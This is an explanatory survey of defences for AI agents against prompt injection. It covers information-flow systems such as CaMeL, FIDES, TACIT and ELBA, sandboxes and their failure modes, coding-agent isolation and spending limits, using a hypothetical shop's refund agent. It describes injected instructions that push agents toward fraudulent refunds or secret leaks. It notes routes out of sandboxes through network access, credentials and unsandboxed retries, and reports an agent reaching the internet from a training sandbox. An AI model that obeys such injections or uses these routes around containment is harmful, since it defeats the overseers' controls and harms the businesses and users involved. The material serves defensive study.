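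For the shop, such a program might contain these lines, modelled on Willison's example:

```python
message = get_complaint("A-17")
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the customer's email address", message)
send_message(recipient=address,
             text="We have received your complaint.")
```

The complaint is untrusted, so `message` and the `address` that the program derived from it are untrusted too. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter can block the call or require an employee's approval. If the program took the address from the shop's order record instead, the interpreter would allow the call without approval.

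The CaMeL paper, in a passage that Willison quotes, says the design provides "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration". It also says that prompt injection is "not fully solved", because somebody has to write and maintain the policies and users may tire of approving exceptions.

### FIDES: hide only what would lower the label

CaMeL's planning model never sees what the tools return. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is less strict. It puts a tool result into a hidden variable only if the result would make the conversation's label more restrictive. An order date from the shop's own database stays visible, while the text of a complaint is hidden in a variable. The model can open the variable if it has to, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label and the agent loses the corresponding permissions.

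The model can also send a narrow question to a quarantined model. Constrained decoding restricts the answer to, say, true or false, and FIDES records this type in the label. A choice between n answers carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a true-or-false answer carries at most one bit. A policy can allow an action based on such an answer even though the answer comes from untrusted text.

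This would suit the shop. The agent could ask only whether the customer reports receiving the wrong colour, and take the order number and price from the shop's records. A dishonest customer could still turn a "no" into a "yes" and get an undeserved $80, but couldn't change the amount or the order. The shop would still need Brooker's rule to stop a second payment.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. They left out the restricted answers, which few of the benchmark's tasks needed. A basic agent without policies followed 152 injections, while FIDES followed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude attacks that the benchmark scored as successful but that proved harmless on manual review.

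FIDES, by design, does not prevent one kind of leak, which security researchers call an implicit flow. Suppose a program reads the fraud notes and then sends the customer one of two standard messages: "Your refund is on its way" if the notes are empty, and "We are looking into your complaint" if they aren't. Neither message copies text from the notes, but the customer can infer whether the staff suspect fraud. FIDES is designed to provide explicit secrecy, a property that covers data copied from a secret but not decisions based on it. Costa and colleagues argue that covering decisions as well would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

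### TACIT: secrets that only pure functions can touch

TACIT, the Scala system, reads files from designated folders into a wrapper type called `Classified`. A program that handles the fraud notes might contain these lines:

```scala
val notes = readClassified("fraud/A-17.txt")
notes.map(text => text.length)                    // accepted
notes.map(text => { outbox.write(text); text })   // rejected
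```

The `map` method applies a function to the hidden text and wraps the result again. It accepts only pure functions, so the compiler rejects the last line, which uses the capability `outbox`. The function can't open a file or a network connection either, because the library calls that do this also require a capability.

The model that wrote the program may run on another company's servers, so the secret has to be kept from it too. If the program prints a wrapped value, the agent receives only `Classified(****)`, while a separate channel shows the real text to the user. When a task needs a model to read the secret, the program can pass it to a second model that the shop trusts and may run on its own machines, and the reply comes back wrapped. This reverses Willison's pattern, in which the planning model is trusted and the reading model is not.

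Odersky and colleagues built a test around a software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks, some involving the secrets, with each of 10 injections. In another 11 tasks, the user asked for secrets outright or impersonated someone in authority. They ran all 131 trials on two models, with and without the wrapper. The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

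| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped secrets, all 131 trials | 100% | 100% |
| Plain secrets, 120 injection trials | 100% | 97.5% |
| Plain secrets, 11 malicious requests | 81.8% | 27.3% |
| Plain secrets, all 131 trials | 98.5% | 91.6% |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked secrets twice and MiniMax 11 times, mostly because the user had asked for them. This is hard to see in the overall percentages because injection trials make up most of the total.

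The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. With it, Sonnet's success rate on the legitimate tasks rose from 83.3 to 99.2 per cent, and MiniMax's from 88.3 to 90.0 per cent. Odersky and colleagues warn that Sonnet's improvement may be an artefact, because without the wrapper it often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

If the compiler and library work as intended, the wrapped result should be 100 per cent for any model, so the trials mainly check the implementation. The guarantee covers only secrecy, and only for secrets in the designated folders. A misled agent could still issue any refund that its capabilities and the shop's rules allow.

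### ELBA and LIO: a label that changes as the program runs

Zhou and colleagues added information-flow control to ELBA by reusing LIO, an established Haskell library. LIO gives each running computation a current label, which summarises everything the computation has read so far. If a program fetches a page from an outside site, the program's label records that site's influence. If the program then tries to write somewhere that requires higher integrity, LIO stops it with an error.

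The check happens at run time, unlike ELBA's check of effect types. A program can therefore pass the type checker, send one message and fail before sending the second.

An agent that had to read everything itself would soon lose most of its permissions. LIO's `toLabeled` function avoids this by running part of a program separately. That part's label can change as it reads untrusted data, but its result comes back sealed, so the outer program's label stays the same. If the separate part is a sub-agent, this resembles Willison's two models, except that the sub-agent can keep its tools because each tool checks the current label before it acts.

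This lets ELBA enforce the strict privilege rule that David C passed on. A sub-agent reading a customer's complaint could still do whatever a customer may do, but nothing more.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where 21 user tasks and 5 injections give 105 combinations. All four models resisted every one of the benchmark's ordinary attacks even without policies, so the team simulated the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received injected text, their modified system removed its real task and gave it only the attacker's text as its prompt. Seven runs gave 735 attempts per model.

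| Model | Injections resisted, no policies | Injections resisted, with policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The policies stopped every injection, including the 310 that had succeeded against Opus 4.7. They also reduced the number of completed tasks by 33 to 44 per cent, depending on the model.

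The perfect score depends on what counts as a violation. In 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies, AgentDojo recorded a successful attack because the agent had visited a certain web address. The policies allow such a visit unless the request carries private data or the agent has already read something sensitive. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 runs by hand and found no breach of the policies. A company that wanted to keep its agent off certain sites would need a stricter policy, and might count those runs as violations.

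### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Tracking labels correctly is difficult, and a small gap can undo the guarantee. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports several gaps in CaMeL. Its interpreter misses some implicit flows, in which a secret affects a variable by causing the program to skip a step. The loop that retries failed programs runs outside the interpreter, so nothing tracks what one attempt reveals to the next. CaMeL also treats untrusted text as trusted once it is inserted into a longer string.

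Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on, including labels on the conversation with the model. They proved that the language satisfies noninterference, which roughly means that people can't learn anything about data they aren't allowed to see from the results they are allowed to see.

Suppose the same program runs in two situations that look identical to the customer, but the fraud notes accuse her in one and clear her in the other. The model's replies are random, so each outcome q that she could observe has a probability in each situation, μ₀(q) in the first and μ₁(q) in the second. The theorem is that if the program always finishes, μ₀(q) = μ₁(q) for every q.

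A program may also fail to finish, for instance because a policy check stops it, and the secret may affect how often that happens. The theorem allows for this. Instead of equality, it guarantees that a single distribution ω exists, with a total of at most 1, such that μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q. If d₀ and d₁ are the probabilities of not finishing, it follows that

½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2.

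With failure rates of 2 and 4 per cent, the two sets of probabilities would differ by at most 3 percentage points on this measure.

The proof uses a hypothetical second way of running the program, which skips any computation as soon as its label rises above what the customer may see. This version never uses the hidden data, so it behaves identically in both situations. It also produces every visible outcome at least as often as the real program does, so its outcomes provide the ω that the theorem needs.

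The theorem holds for every program in the language, including programs the model writes while the agent is running. The proof is in Lean, and so is the interpreter that runs the agents and calls the model. Of the earlier systems, FIDES has a theorem about one particular agent loop, and CaMeL has no comparable theorem, though its paper calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for future work.

Without exceptions, noninterference would make many tasks impossible, so the language has an operation called `endorse`, which marks untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data can't expose secrets. But it lets untrusted text influence actions, as their experiment showed. Their agent, Randori, has the model practise on simulated data until its program works, and only then runs the program on real data. This keeps errors caused by outside text from reaching the model as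 it writes. Across three models and 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, two attacks succeeded.

In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the file because the task required it. With endorsement switched off, the agent blocked the attack but couldn't complete the legitimate version of the task. According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper excludes this case from its threat model. Labels record where an instruction came from, so they can't show that a file's contents are fraudulent once the user has said to follow it.

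### How much useful work the policies block

Every group that compared agents with and without policy checks found that agents completed fewer tasks with the checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, rounded to whole numbers.

| Agent and test | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, four AgentDojo domains (Costa and colleagues) | 70–99% | 20–73% |
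| FIDES, same domains (Costa and colleagues) | 50–65% | 41–59% |
| CaMeL, Slack tasks, four models (Zhou and colleagues) | 62–81% | 19–29% |
| ELBA, same tasks and models (Zhou and colleagues) | 67–86% | 38–48% |
| CaMeL, banking tasks, two models (Garby and colleagues) | 67–71% | 38% |

The rows come from different models and policies, so they can't be used to rank the systems. ELBA's lead over CaMeL was measured on only 21 tasks, and for at least one model the confidence interval includes no difference. The lead was clearer under attack, where there were five times as many trials. ELBA took about three times as long to run, because it calls the model again as new data arrives.

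Researchers with competing systems ran CaMeL for these comparisons, and its own paper gives better figures. Odersky and colleagues quote them beside TACIT's results with the same two models:

| Tasks completed | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
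| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

CaMeL did better in six of the eight comparisons, despite one near-total failure on travel tasks. Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials. TACIT's single failure barely counts as a breach, since the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel. CaMeL's 68.6 per cent on Slack tasks is far above what Zhou and colleagues measured, probably because the models and settings differed. Garby and colleagues advise treating all such comparisons between papers as only a rough guide.

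The policy ought to block some of the lost tasks. Others fail because the model uses the system poorly, for example by confusing variable names or reading untrusted data it doesn't need. Better models should complete more of these. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent with the same policies.

### Fewer requests for approval

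*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that these comparisons leave out the main benefit of information-flow control. The unprotected agents in them act without asking anyone, whereas many products ask the user before any action with serious consequences. An agent that tracks labels needs to ask only when a call breaks the policy, because the policy already guarantees that the other calls are safe from injection.

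They propose two measures. The first is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. The second, TCR@k, is the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each. If vᵢ is the number of policy-breaking calls in task i, then for n tasks

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n.

Earlier studies compared protected agents at k = 0 with unprotected agents at unlimited k. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate.

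Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the model is given the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Before opening a hidden variable, the model must give a reason and list its planned next calls. Compared with FIDES, Prudentia reduced the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9 per cent more tasks without any approvals. It needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark whose tasks never require decisions based on untrusted data.

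Kolluri and colleagues measured this with no attacks under way and assumed that the user approves every necessary call. Their results show how often an agent would interrupt someone, but not whether that person would notice an attack. Fewer prompts may also help people notice attacks, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

Prudentia needs fewer approvals in some cases because it asks the user to endorse data instead of individual calls. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This works well if the user can judge the whole email. But an employee who endorsed the complaint about A-17 would also endorse the line hidden from human readers. The agent's request for an $8,000 refund would then count as trusted, and the employee would not be asked to approve it separately. The shop's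 refund rule would still have to stop it.

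## What does a sandbox confine, and on what does it depend?

A sandbox restricts code while it runs, without needing to analyze it. It also restricts any external programs the code starts, which a type checker doesn't control. The shop could therefore let its agent's code tool run ordinary Python, provided that the program can't escape the sandbox and that the sandbox contains nothing dangerous.

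*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where that boundary lies. The code may share the host computer's operating-system kernel, which restricts what the code can do. It may run inside a language runtime, such as one for WebAssembly. Or it may have its own kernel in a virtual machine.

### Sharing the host's kernel

A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the kernel does the work or refuses. Linux and macOS let a process run under extra restrictions on these calls, and any processes it starts inherit them. Agent sandboxes mostly use four mechanisms:

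- Namespaces give a process its own view of part of a Linux system. A process in a new network namespace has no connection to the outside until someone adds one, and a process in a new mount namespace can have its own arrangement of files and folders.
- Seccomp filters block system calls by type. They can also check simple numerical arguments, but they can't read a file name, because the call contains only the name's address in memory.
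- Landlock lets a Linux process give up access to files and network ports. The process needs no administrator rights to do this and can't reverse it.
- Seatbelt, on macOS, enforces a profile of permitted and forbidden operations.

Containers such as Docker's use namespaces and seccomp filters. They also use cgroups to cap memory and processor time, and an image to supply the container's files. Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, sets up namespaces without an image.

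Code in such a sandbox can still reach any files and services the policy permits, and it can make many system calls to the kernel it shares with the rest of the computer. A bug in how the kernel handles a permitted call could break the boundary, so the trusted base includes the entire kernel, along with the program that sets up the restrictions. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which describes a sandbox that uses Landlock and seccomp, explicitly excludes kernel vulnerabilities from its threat model.

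### Running inside a language runtime

WebAssembly is a low-level instruction format that browsers and other programs can run. A developer can compile a program into a WebAssembly module, or compile a Python interpreter and give it scripts to run. The runtime checks the module's structure before starting it. The module's memory is a block of bytes separate from the runtime's own memory, and the runtime stops the module if it tries to read or write past its end. No WebAssembly instruction makes a system call, so the module can affect the outside world only through functions that the host supplies.

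The shop could give a module only two functions, one that returns an invoice's text and one that accepts a total. The module could not then contact the payment service. TACIT's capabilities follow a similar principle, but TACIT checks source code in one language, while a WebAssembly runtime confines code compiled from many languages.

The module can still corrupt its own data, return a wrong total or loop forever. The trusted base consists of the runtime, the process it runs in and every function the host supplies. If the shop supplied a function that opened any path it received, the module would have access to the whole disk even if the runtime worked correctly.

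A module can start quickly because it needs neither a new kernel nor a container. Translation and memory checks can slow it down while it runs, but neither Prasakis nor Wang and Zheng measured how much. For coding agents, compatibility is probably a bigger obstacle than speed, because they constantly run compilers, package managers and version-control tools, and a module can't start these programs unless the host does it. Only two of the 21 other sandboxes that Prasakis lists use a language runtime. Capsule runs WebAssembly, and pctx uses Chrome's JavaScript engine.

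### A kernel of its own

A virtual machine runs a second kernel, called the guest, on the same computer. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. A program on the host, called the virtual machine monitor, supplies devices such as a disk and a network card. A microVM is a virtual machine with a stripped-down kernel and few devices.

Code in a microVM can become administrator, install software or crash its kernel without changing the host. To reach the host's files, it would have to break through the monitor or use a deliberately opened connection, such as a shared folder. The confinement therefore depends on the security of the processor, the monitor, the host's virtualization software and all such connections.

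Amazon Web Services runs code for its customers in microVMs called Firecracker. Marc Brooker, who proposed the shop's refund rule, is one of Firecracker's designers. Wang and Zheng's own sandbox shares the host's kernel, but they say a microVM "remains the right answer" when customers who don't trust each other run hostile code on the same machine.

They list these approximate start-up times:

| Sandbox | Kernel that handles the code's system calls | Start-up time |
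|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | The host's | 6 ms |
| Bubblewrap and a similar tool, Firejail | The host's | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | A separate guest kernel | 100 ms |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | The host's | 300 ms |

Wang and Zheng describe tests only for Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are rough. Still, a stronger boundary doesn't necessarily take longer to start. Docker, for example, shares the host's kernel but has to prepare an image and namespaces. The slowdown while running is harder to compare. In their test, Docker handled about 76 per cent as many database requests as an unsandboxed program. They say that gVisor slows system calls and can cause problems for build tools. They don't report how much Firecracker slows a running program.

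### One command from the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent has written a Python script, `total.py`, to add up 200 invoices. A hidden instruction in one invoice has misled the model, so the script also tries to read the staff's fraud notes and issue a refund. The shop runs the script in a sandbox like Sandlock. The sandbox's policy lets the script read Python's own files and the folder `/invoices`, write to a scratch folder, use up to 512 megabytes of memory and run up to four processes, but not access the network.

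1. The host creates a process and applies the restrictions before Python starts. Neither Python nor anything it launches can lift them.
2. The script opens an invoice, and the kernel allows it. The script then tries to open the fraud notes, and the kernel returns an error because the policy doesn't include their folder.
3. The script tries to contact the payment service. The policy lists no permitted destinations, so the connection fails.
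4. The script looks for a payment key. It can't read a key stored in a forbidden folder, but many programs keep keys in environment variables, which a new process normally inherits. The host has to remove those variables before starting Python.
5. If the script keeps starting processes or requesting memory, it reaches the policy's limits. A limit on processor use would slow an endless loop without ending it, so the host also needs a timeout.
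6. The script prints a total, and the host adds this output to the conversation.

The sandbox doesn't check the total. It also doesn't check whether the output contains another instruction for the model, so the host should label the output as untrusted, like the invoices it came from. The resource limits apply only to the shop's computer, so the shop needs a separate budget for its bill from the model's provider.

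### Why the network and credentials matter as much as the kernel

If the shop put its payment key inside the sandbox and allowed connections to the payment service, the script could issue a refund without breaking any boundary, even if the sandbox had a separate kernel. Anthropic similarly warns that every kind of sandbox it describes can leak anything the agent can read if outgoing traffic is allowed, and that the agent can change the project's code if the sandbox includes a writable copy of the project folder.

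Restrictions on files and the network also depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out SSH keys, which give access to other machines, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

The invoice script needs no network, but coding agents need to download packages and read documentation. Sandboxes often send the agents' traffic through a proxy, a program outside the boundary that checks each destination against a list. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands in Claude Code have no direct route to the network, so tools that don't use the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect even to a permitted site.

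By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the site's name but doesn't decrypt the traffic. Like Adam and colleagues' sandbox, it therefore couldn't let the agent look up a payment while blocking a refund. Sandlock can make that distinction because its rules can specify the request type and the path on the site. For encrypted traffic, the program inside must accept a certificate from the sandbox before the proxy can decrypt its requests. The proxy can then read everything the program sends, including passwords, which makes it a more sensitive part of the trusted base.

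A sandbox may restrict writing much more than reading, which can leave credentials readable. By default, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. But these commands can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block, so the user has to name each file and variable to be blocked.

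Claude Code can also mask a credential. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential in requests to chosen sites. Code inside the sandbox can't leak a credential it never receives, but its requests to those sites still use it. If the shop masked its payment credential and permitted requests to the payment site, `total.py` could still issue refunds that bypass the refund predicate.

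### Sandlock: static rules and a small supervisor

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for agents on developers' own Linux machines. Such an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of several hundred milliseconds per command would be noticeable. Sandlock doesn't need administrator rights, which developers often lack. It denies access to everything in the home folder, including source code and SSH keys, unless the policy grants it.

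Sandlock separates rules that can be fixed before a command starts from decisions that depend on what the command does. Landlock and seccomp enforce the fixed rules, such as which folders the command may read, inside the kernel. For other decisions, such as whether a connection leads to a permitted site, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock denies the operation. It will not run on Linux versions before 6.12, which lack some of the Landlock features it needs.

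Passing decisions to a supervisor creates a timing problem like the one that could give the shop's customer two refunds. Another part of the program might change a connection's destination after the supervisor has checked it. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the destination, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection itself.

The host can also tighten the rules while a command is running. For example, it can allow network access while the command installs packages and revoke it when the tests begin. The host may detect the start of the tests by the name of a program, but Wang and Zheng warn against treating the name as a security boundary, since hostile code can use a different one. The protection comes from the restrictions the host then applies.

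Sandlock can also collect a command's file changes in a separate layer, so that the host can inspect them and then keep all of them or none. This gives files the all-or-nothing behaviour that Adam and colleagues suggested for grouped tool calls.

Sandlock can also connect several sandboxes into a pipeline. One stage might read private invoices without network access and pass its output to a stage that has network access but can't open the invoices. The kernel enforces the kind of separation that Willison's two-model pattern relies on. The kernel doesn't check the data passed between stages, so a compromised first stage could mislead the second or pass it private data. Wang and Zheng recommend adding defences that track where data came from.

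They tested Sandlock on a six-core machine with 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a command that prints one line | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Database writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Database response time that 99% of requests stay within | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long |
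| Round trip for a small network message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The database results are for Redis, with 50 clients making requests at once. Sandlock's small differences in those results are within the variation between runs. In the last test, the supervisor had to handle every message, which almost tripled the round-trip time. Wang and Zheng argue that an extra 35 microseconds is negligible for agents, because a call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

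Sandlock also gave the required result in each of ten checks of its restrictions, which included attempts to read a forbidden folder, connect to an unlisted site and exceed the process limit. These checks show that the basic rules work, but they don't measure how well the sandbox would withstand a determined attacker.

Sandlock's resource limits are weaker than its file rules. The supervisor estimates memory use from certain requests the program makes to the kernel, so it misses some growth that happens without them. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for accidental overuse, but they say that cgroups, which work inside the kernel, offer stronger protection against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

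### SideKernel: a virtual machine that people might use

A sandbox protects only the people who use it. Before building SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used such agents. Only 26 of the 68 (38.2 per cent) ran their agents in an isolated environment. Another 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried it. Of those 35, 21 said they had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options and 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort for their work.

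Prasakis calls the survey informal. He recruited people through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so he expects the share among all users to be considerably lower than 38.2 per cent. But the question may have missed some sandboxing, because 7 of the 35 people who said they had "never" used an isolated environment also said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, the share in this sample would rise to 49 per cent.

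The 33 current and former users most often complained about having to set up their tools again and about getting network connections to work, with eight mentions each. Seven had trouble sharing files with the host. SideKernel is designed to remove these obstacles. The user types `sidekernel` in a project folder, and the program boots a small Linux virtual machine with Claude Code installed and the folder already shared. Software the user installs can remain available in later sessions.

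Prasakis assumes that the agent is hostile and has full control inside the virtual machine, whether because of an injection or the model's own error. But he accepts some risks for convenience. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared folder. SideKernel also automatically makes any network port the agent opens inside the machine available on the host, which could expose the user to a malicious service.

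The user can cut off all outgoing traffic except to Anthropic's API, which Claude needs to work. Restoring the traffic requires the user's approval outside the virtual machine. SideKernel can't yet allow traffic to a chosen list of other sites. A proxy on the host adds Claude's login credential to Claude's requests, so the virtual machine doesn't hold the credential after the first login. The user's other secrets don't yet have similar protection.

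To evaluate SideKernel, Prasakis turned the complaints into 23 tests for sandbox features, such as sharing a file while running or keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. SideKernel did best at sharing files, and Docker did best at network controls.

Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests, and he acknowledges the possible bias. The tests also count features without measuring how easy they are to use. He reports no start-up or running times, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. He bases his case for its security on the separation that virtual machines provide in general.

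### What eleven coding agents provide

Whether people run a sandbox also depends on what their agent includes. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven agents in their July 2026 versions and found that they ranged from having built-in isolation on three operating systems to having none.

| Agent | Isolation found in the source code |
|---|---|
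| Codex | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, processes with reduced rights on Windows |
| Gemini CLI | Docker, Bubblewrap or other tools on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, processes with reduced rights on Windows |
| Claude Code | Optional sandbox using Bubblewrap or Seatbelt |
| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | A choice of Docker, Singularity or Bubblewrap |
| Hermes | Containers or remote machines, but no isolation when commands run locally |
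| Pi | None built in, but available through extensions |
| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None |

Barbaste and colleagues consider Codex's investment in sandboxing the most serious of the eleven. The sandbox keeps version-control data and Codex's own settings read-only, even in folders where the agent may write. OpenAI agrees in its documentation that the operating system enforces the local sandbox, and adds that network access is off by default. According to OpenAI, the usual mode for local work lets Codex edit files and run routine commands in the workspace. Another mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the restrictions on files and the network.

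Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to its documentation, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux environment. If a user turns the sandbox on but a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. An organisation that depends on the sandbox can change a setting so that Claude Code won't start in that case.

When the sandbox is on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start. It doesn't cover Claude's file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that users set to run at certain events). A rule that stops shell commands from reading a folder therefore doesn't stop Claude's file reader, which follows separate permission rules. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

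If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. The user or a classifier decides, depending on the mode, but an existing allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. The broad rules that many users had written for shell commands can therefore weaken the sandbox too. A strict setting turns off these retries.

Even large products can lack a sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues found no operating-system isolation in Hermes, which has about 642,000 lines of code, or in OpenCode, which has about 578,000. Instead of a sandbox, OpenCode analyses the syntax of each command before deciding whether to ask for permission, and Mistral Vibe checks tools and file paths against permission rules.

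Pi's developers left out a sandbox on purpose, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Users of these agents can still add a boundary from outside. For example, Pirch and colleagues describe Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a more restricted environment.

### When containment fails

Sandbox failures have recurred in three areas. The first is misconfiguration. Pirch and colleagues found that the agents they studied take detailed knowledge and careful setup to run securely. The second is flaws in network filters. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported one in a widely used commercial sandbox. The third is that a trusted program outside the sandbox may act on a file written by code inside it. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to its own settings and to some files that Git, code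 editors and command shells load automatically, even in folders where the agent may otherwise write.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox, and the company took two and a half hours to stop it, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The following month, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

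OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's response. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system connects all the workloads in which research models produce output, including training and evaluation. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if it goes down itself. The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so the length of a future incident would also depend on how quickly OpenAI's monitoring detected it.

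## How can a runtime cap what an agent spends?

The resource limits in a sandbox protect the shop's own computer, but most of the cost of running an agent comes from the model's provider, which charges for every token the model reads and writes. Later calls tend to cost more because the conversation keeps growing, and an agent stuck in a loop adds to the bill until something stops it. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a report from late 2025 about two agents that kept asking each other for clarification. The system had no budget or stopping condition, nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

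### What a limit can count

| What it limits | Who can enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens in one model call | The provider | Stops generating at the limit |
| Turns (rounds of the loop) | The host | Counts rounds and ends the run |
| Tool calls | The host | Refuses the next call |
| Wall time (time by the clock) | The host | Checks the clock between actions, or sets a timeout on a tool |
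| Processor time and memory | The operating system or sandbox | Slows or stops the process |
| Money | The host, a gateway or the provider | Adds up the price of each response |

A gateway is a program that passes requests from many applications to the model providers.

The host can enforce a limit on turns or tool calls exactly, because the next one always adds one to the count. The price of a model call depends on how much the model writes, which is unknown until the response arrives. Ye and Tan therefore classify limits on rounds, calls and time as fully enforceable and a limit on cost as approximate.

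A limit on rounds is a poor substitute for a spending limit because it doesn't account for what each round costs. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, gave agents a task that led to repeated retries and set a cap of two cents. Agents built with three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, exceeded the cap in all 30 runs per framework, although each framework had a round limit and counted rounds correctly. In a similar test with a cap of about half a cent, the overshoot reached 1,395 per cent of the cap with Claude Haiku 4.5.

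### What current libraries offer

The table covers four libraries for building agents and one gateway, mostly as of November and December 2026. The OpenAI entry is based on the February version of OpenAI's *Running agents*, which does not describe a limit on how much money an agent can spend.

| Software | Limits on counts and time | Limit on money | When it checks the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | `max_turns` | `max_budget_usd` | After each response |
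| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns`, timeouts on function tools | None described | |
| Pydantic AI | Requests (50 by default), tool calls, tokens | `cost_limit` | After each response |
| SpendLimits, an add-on for Pydantic AI | Tokens | Per run, conversation, day or month, or in total | After each response |
| LiteLLM gateway | Request and token rates, iterations per agent session | `max_budget` per gateway, team, user or key | Once recorded spending has crossed the limit |

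Every money limit in the table refuses further requests only after spending has exceeded it. According to Pydantic's *Spend*, SpendLimits "does not keep spend under the ceiling". Anthropic says spending can pass `max_budget_usd` by the cost of one response, plus whatever any running sub-agents spend before they stop, and advises developers to leave room for this. If neither of its two limits is set, the Claude Agent SDK runs until the model finishes by itself.

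Limits on counts also have exceptions. Pydantic AI checks its tool-call limit before running the next call, but it counts only successful calls. A tool that keeps failing won't reach that limit, so the request limit has to stop the loop. The request limit doesn't count automatic retries by the provider's client library, so 50 counted requests may be more than 50 real ones. Pydantic AI normally checks token limits after a response. Developers can have it count the input tokens beforehand, which takes an extra request to the provider.

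Developers also need to know when a counter resets. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* says that `max_budget_usd` caps spending only within the current call to the library. If the shop resumes yesterday's conversation in a new call, yesterday's spending doesn't count, and a `/clear` command also resets the budget. SpendLimits keeps its counters in the memory of one process by default, so ten processes with a daily budget of $100 each could spend $1,000 between them unless the developer connects them all to a shared database.

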